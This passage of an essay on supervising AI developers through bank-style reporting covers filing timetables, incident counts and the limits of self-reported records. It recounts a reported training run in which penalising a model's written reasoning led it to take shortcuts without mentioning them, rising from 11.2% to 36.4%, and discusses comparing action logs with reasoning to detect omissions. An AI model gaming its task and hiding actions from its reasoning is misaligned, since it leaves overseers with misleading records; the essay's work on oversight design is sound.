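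Quarterly reporting would be too slow for some purposes. If a company began using a model internally on 1 January and reported on the Federal Reserve's usual quarterly timetable, its filing would be due on 17 May. On the monthly timetable, the supervisor would still wait about two months. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, found that the pace of capability gains rose by 90% in April 2024, so even a forecast based on recent filings could soon be wrong.

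A company could report a serious incident within hours, notify the supervisor before first using a new model, and send routine counts monthly. These records could all use the same model identifier so that the supervisor's staff could link them later.

Changing a reporting form may be harder than filing it quickly. The Federal Reserve's new fields on nondepository lenders will arrive 27 months later than planned, and by then an AI company may have replaced its models several times. Mehta proposes a review at least once a year, with an emergency procedure for new kinds of risk. A regulator would probably also need an open field for incidents that fit no existing category, though these entries would be hard to compare.

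None of this ensures that supervisors will act on what they receive. *Experts Everywhere* says supervisors missed a basic mismatch between short-term borrowing and long-term lending before Silvergate, Signature and First Republic failed. Hill also accepts that supervisors have failed to prevent major collapses and are often criticised for being too close to banks. Mehta would assign each type of report to a working group in advance, with agreed first steps such as cutting a model's network access. That could speed up the response, but someone would still have to recognise the danger and be willing to order a profitable company to stop.

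### When AI records go wrong

AI records would have many of the same faults as loan records. Two developers might count the same event differently, or one might enter zero for something it hadn't checked. Incident counts also depend on how hard a company searches. If one developer scans every transcript and finds 20 incidents while another scans a tenth and finds five, the second may well have the worse problem. A useful filing would include how many transcripts the company searched, how it chose them and how often its method missed planted examples.

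Unlike a mortgage, an AI model produces part of its own record. The Systemic Risk Centre (2025) notes that when a bank uses AI, the supervisor tries to control the bank, which in turn has to control its AI. An AI developer is in the same position, so even an honest company may file a misleading record if its model conceals its own actions.

Training can accidentally make this worse. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. The model then discussed shortcuts openly 61% less often, which looked like an improvement, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

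A supervisor who counted shortcuts by reading the written reasoning would therefore have needed a different correction after the mistake. If the reasoning mentioned 100 shortcuts, the total would have been about 113 at the old rate and 157 at the new one. A supervisor still using the old correction would have missed more than a quarter of the true total, and the written reasoning might not have revealed the change.

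Google uses the episode to explain why it doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. Regulators could create the same problem if they fined companies for each bad thought in the logs, since the easiest way to avoid fines might be to train models to leave such thoughts out of their written reasoning. Regulators would do better to penalize harmful actions and keep the reasoning as evidence.

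Supervisors would also need records that the model doesn't write itself, such as logs of the commands it ran, the files it changed and the network connections it made. Comparing these logs with the model's written reasoning would show what share of its actions the reasoning left out. The company could report that share for each version of the model, along with any training that rewarded or penalized the reasoning, so that supervisors didn't treat records from before and after that training as comparable.

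An executive could attest that no such training had taken place, just as the chief financial officers of some banks attest that their filings are accurate. But Google applied its penalty by mistake, and an executive who didn't yet know about the mistake could have signed in good faith.
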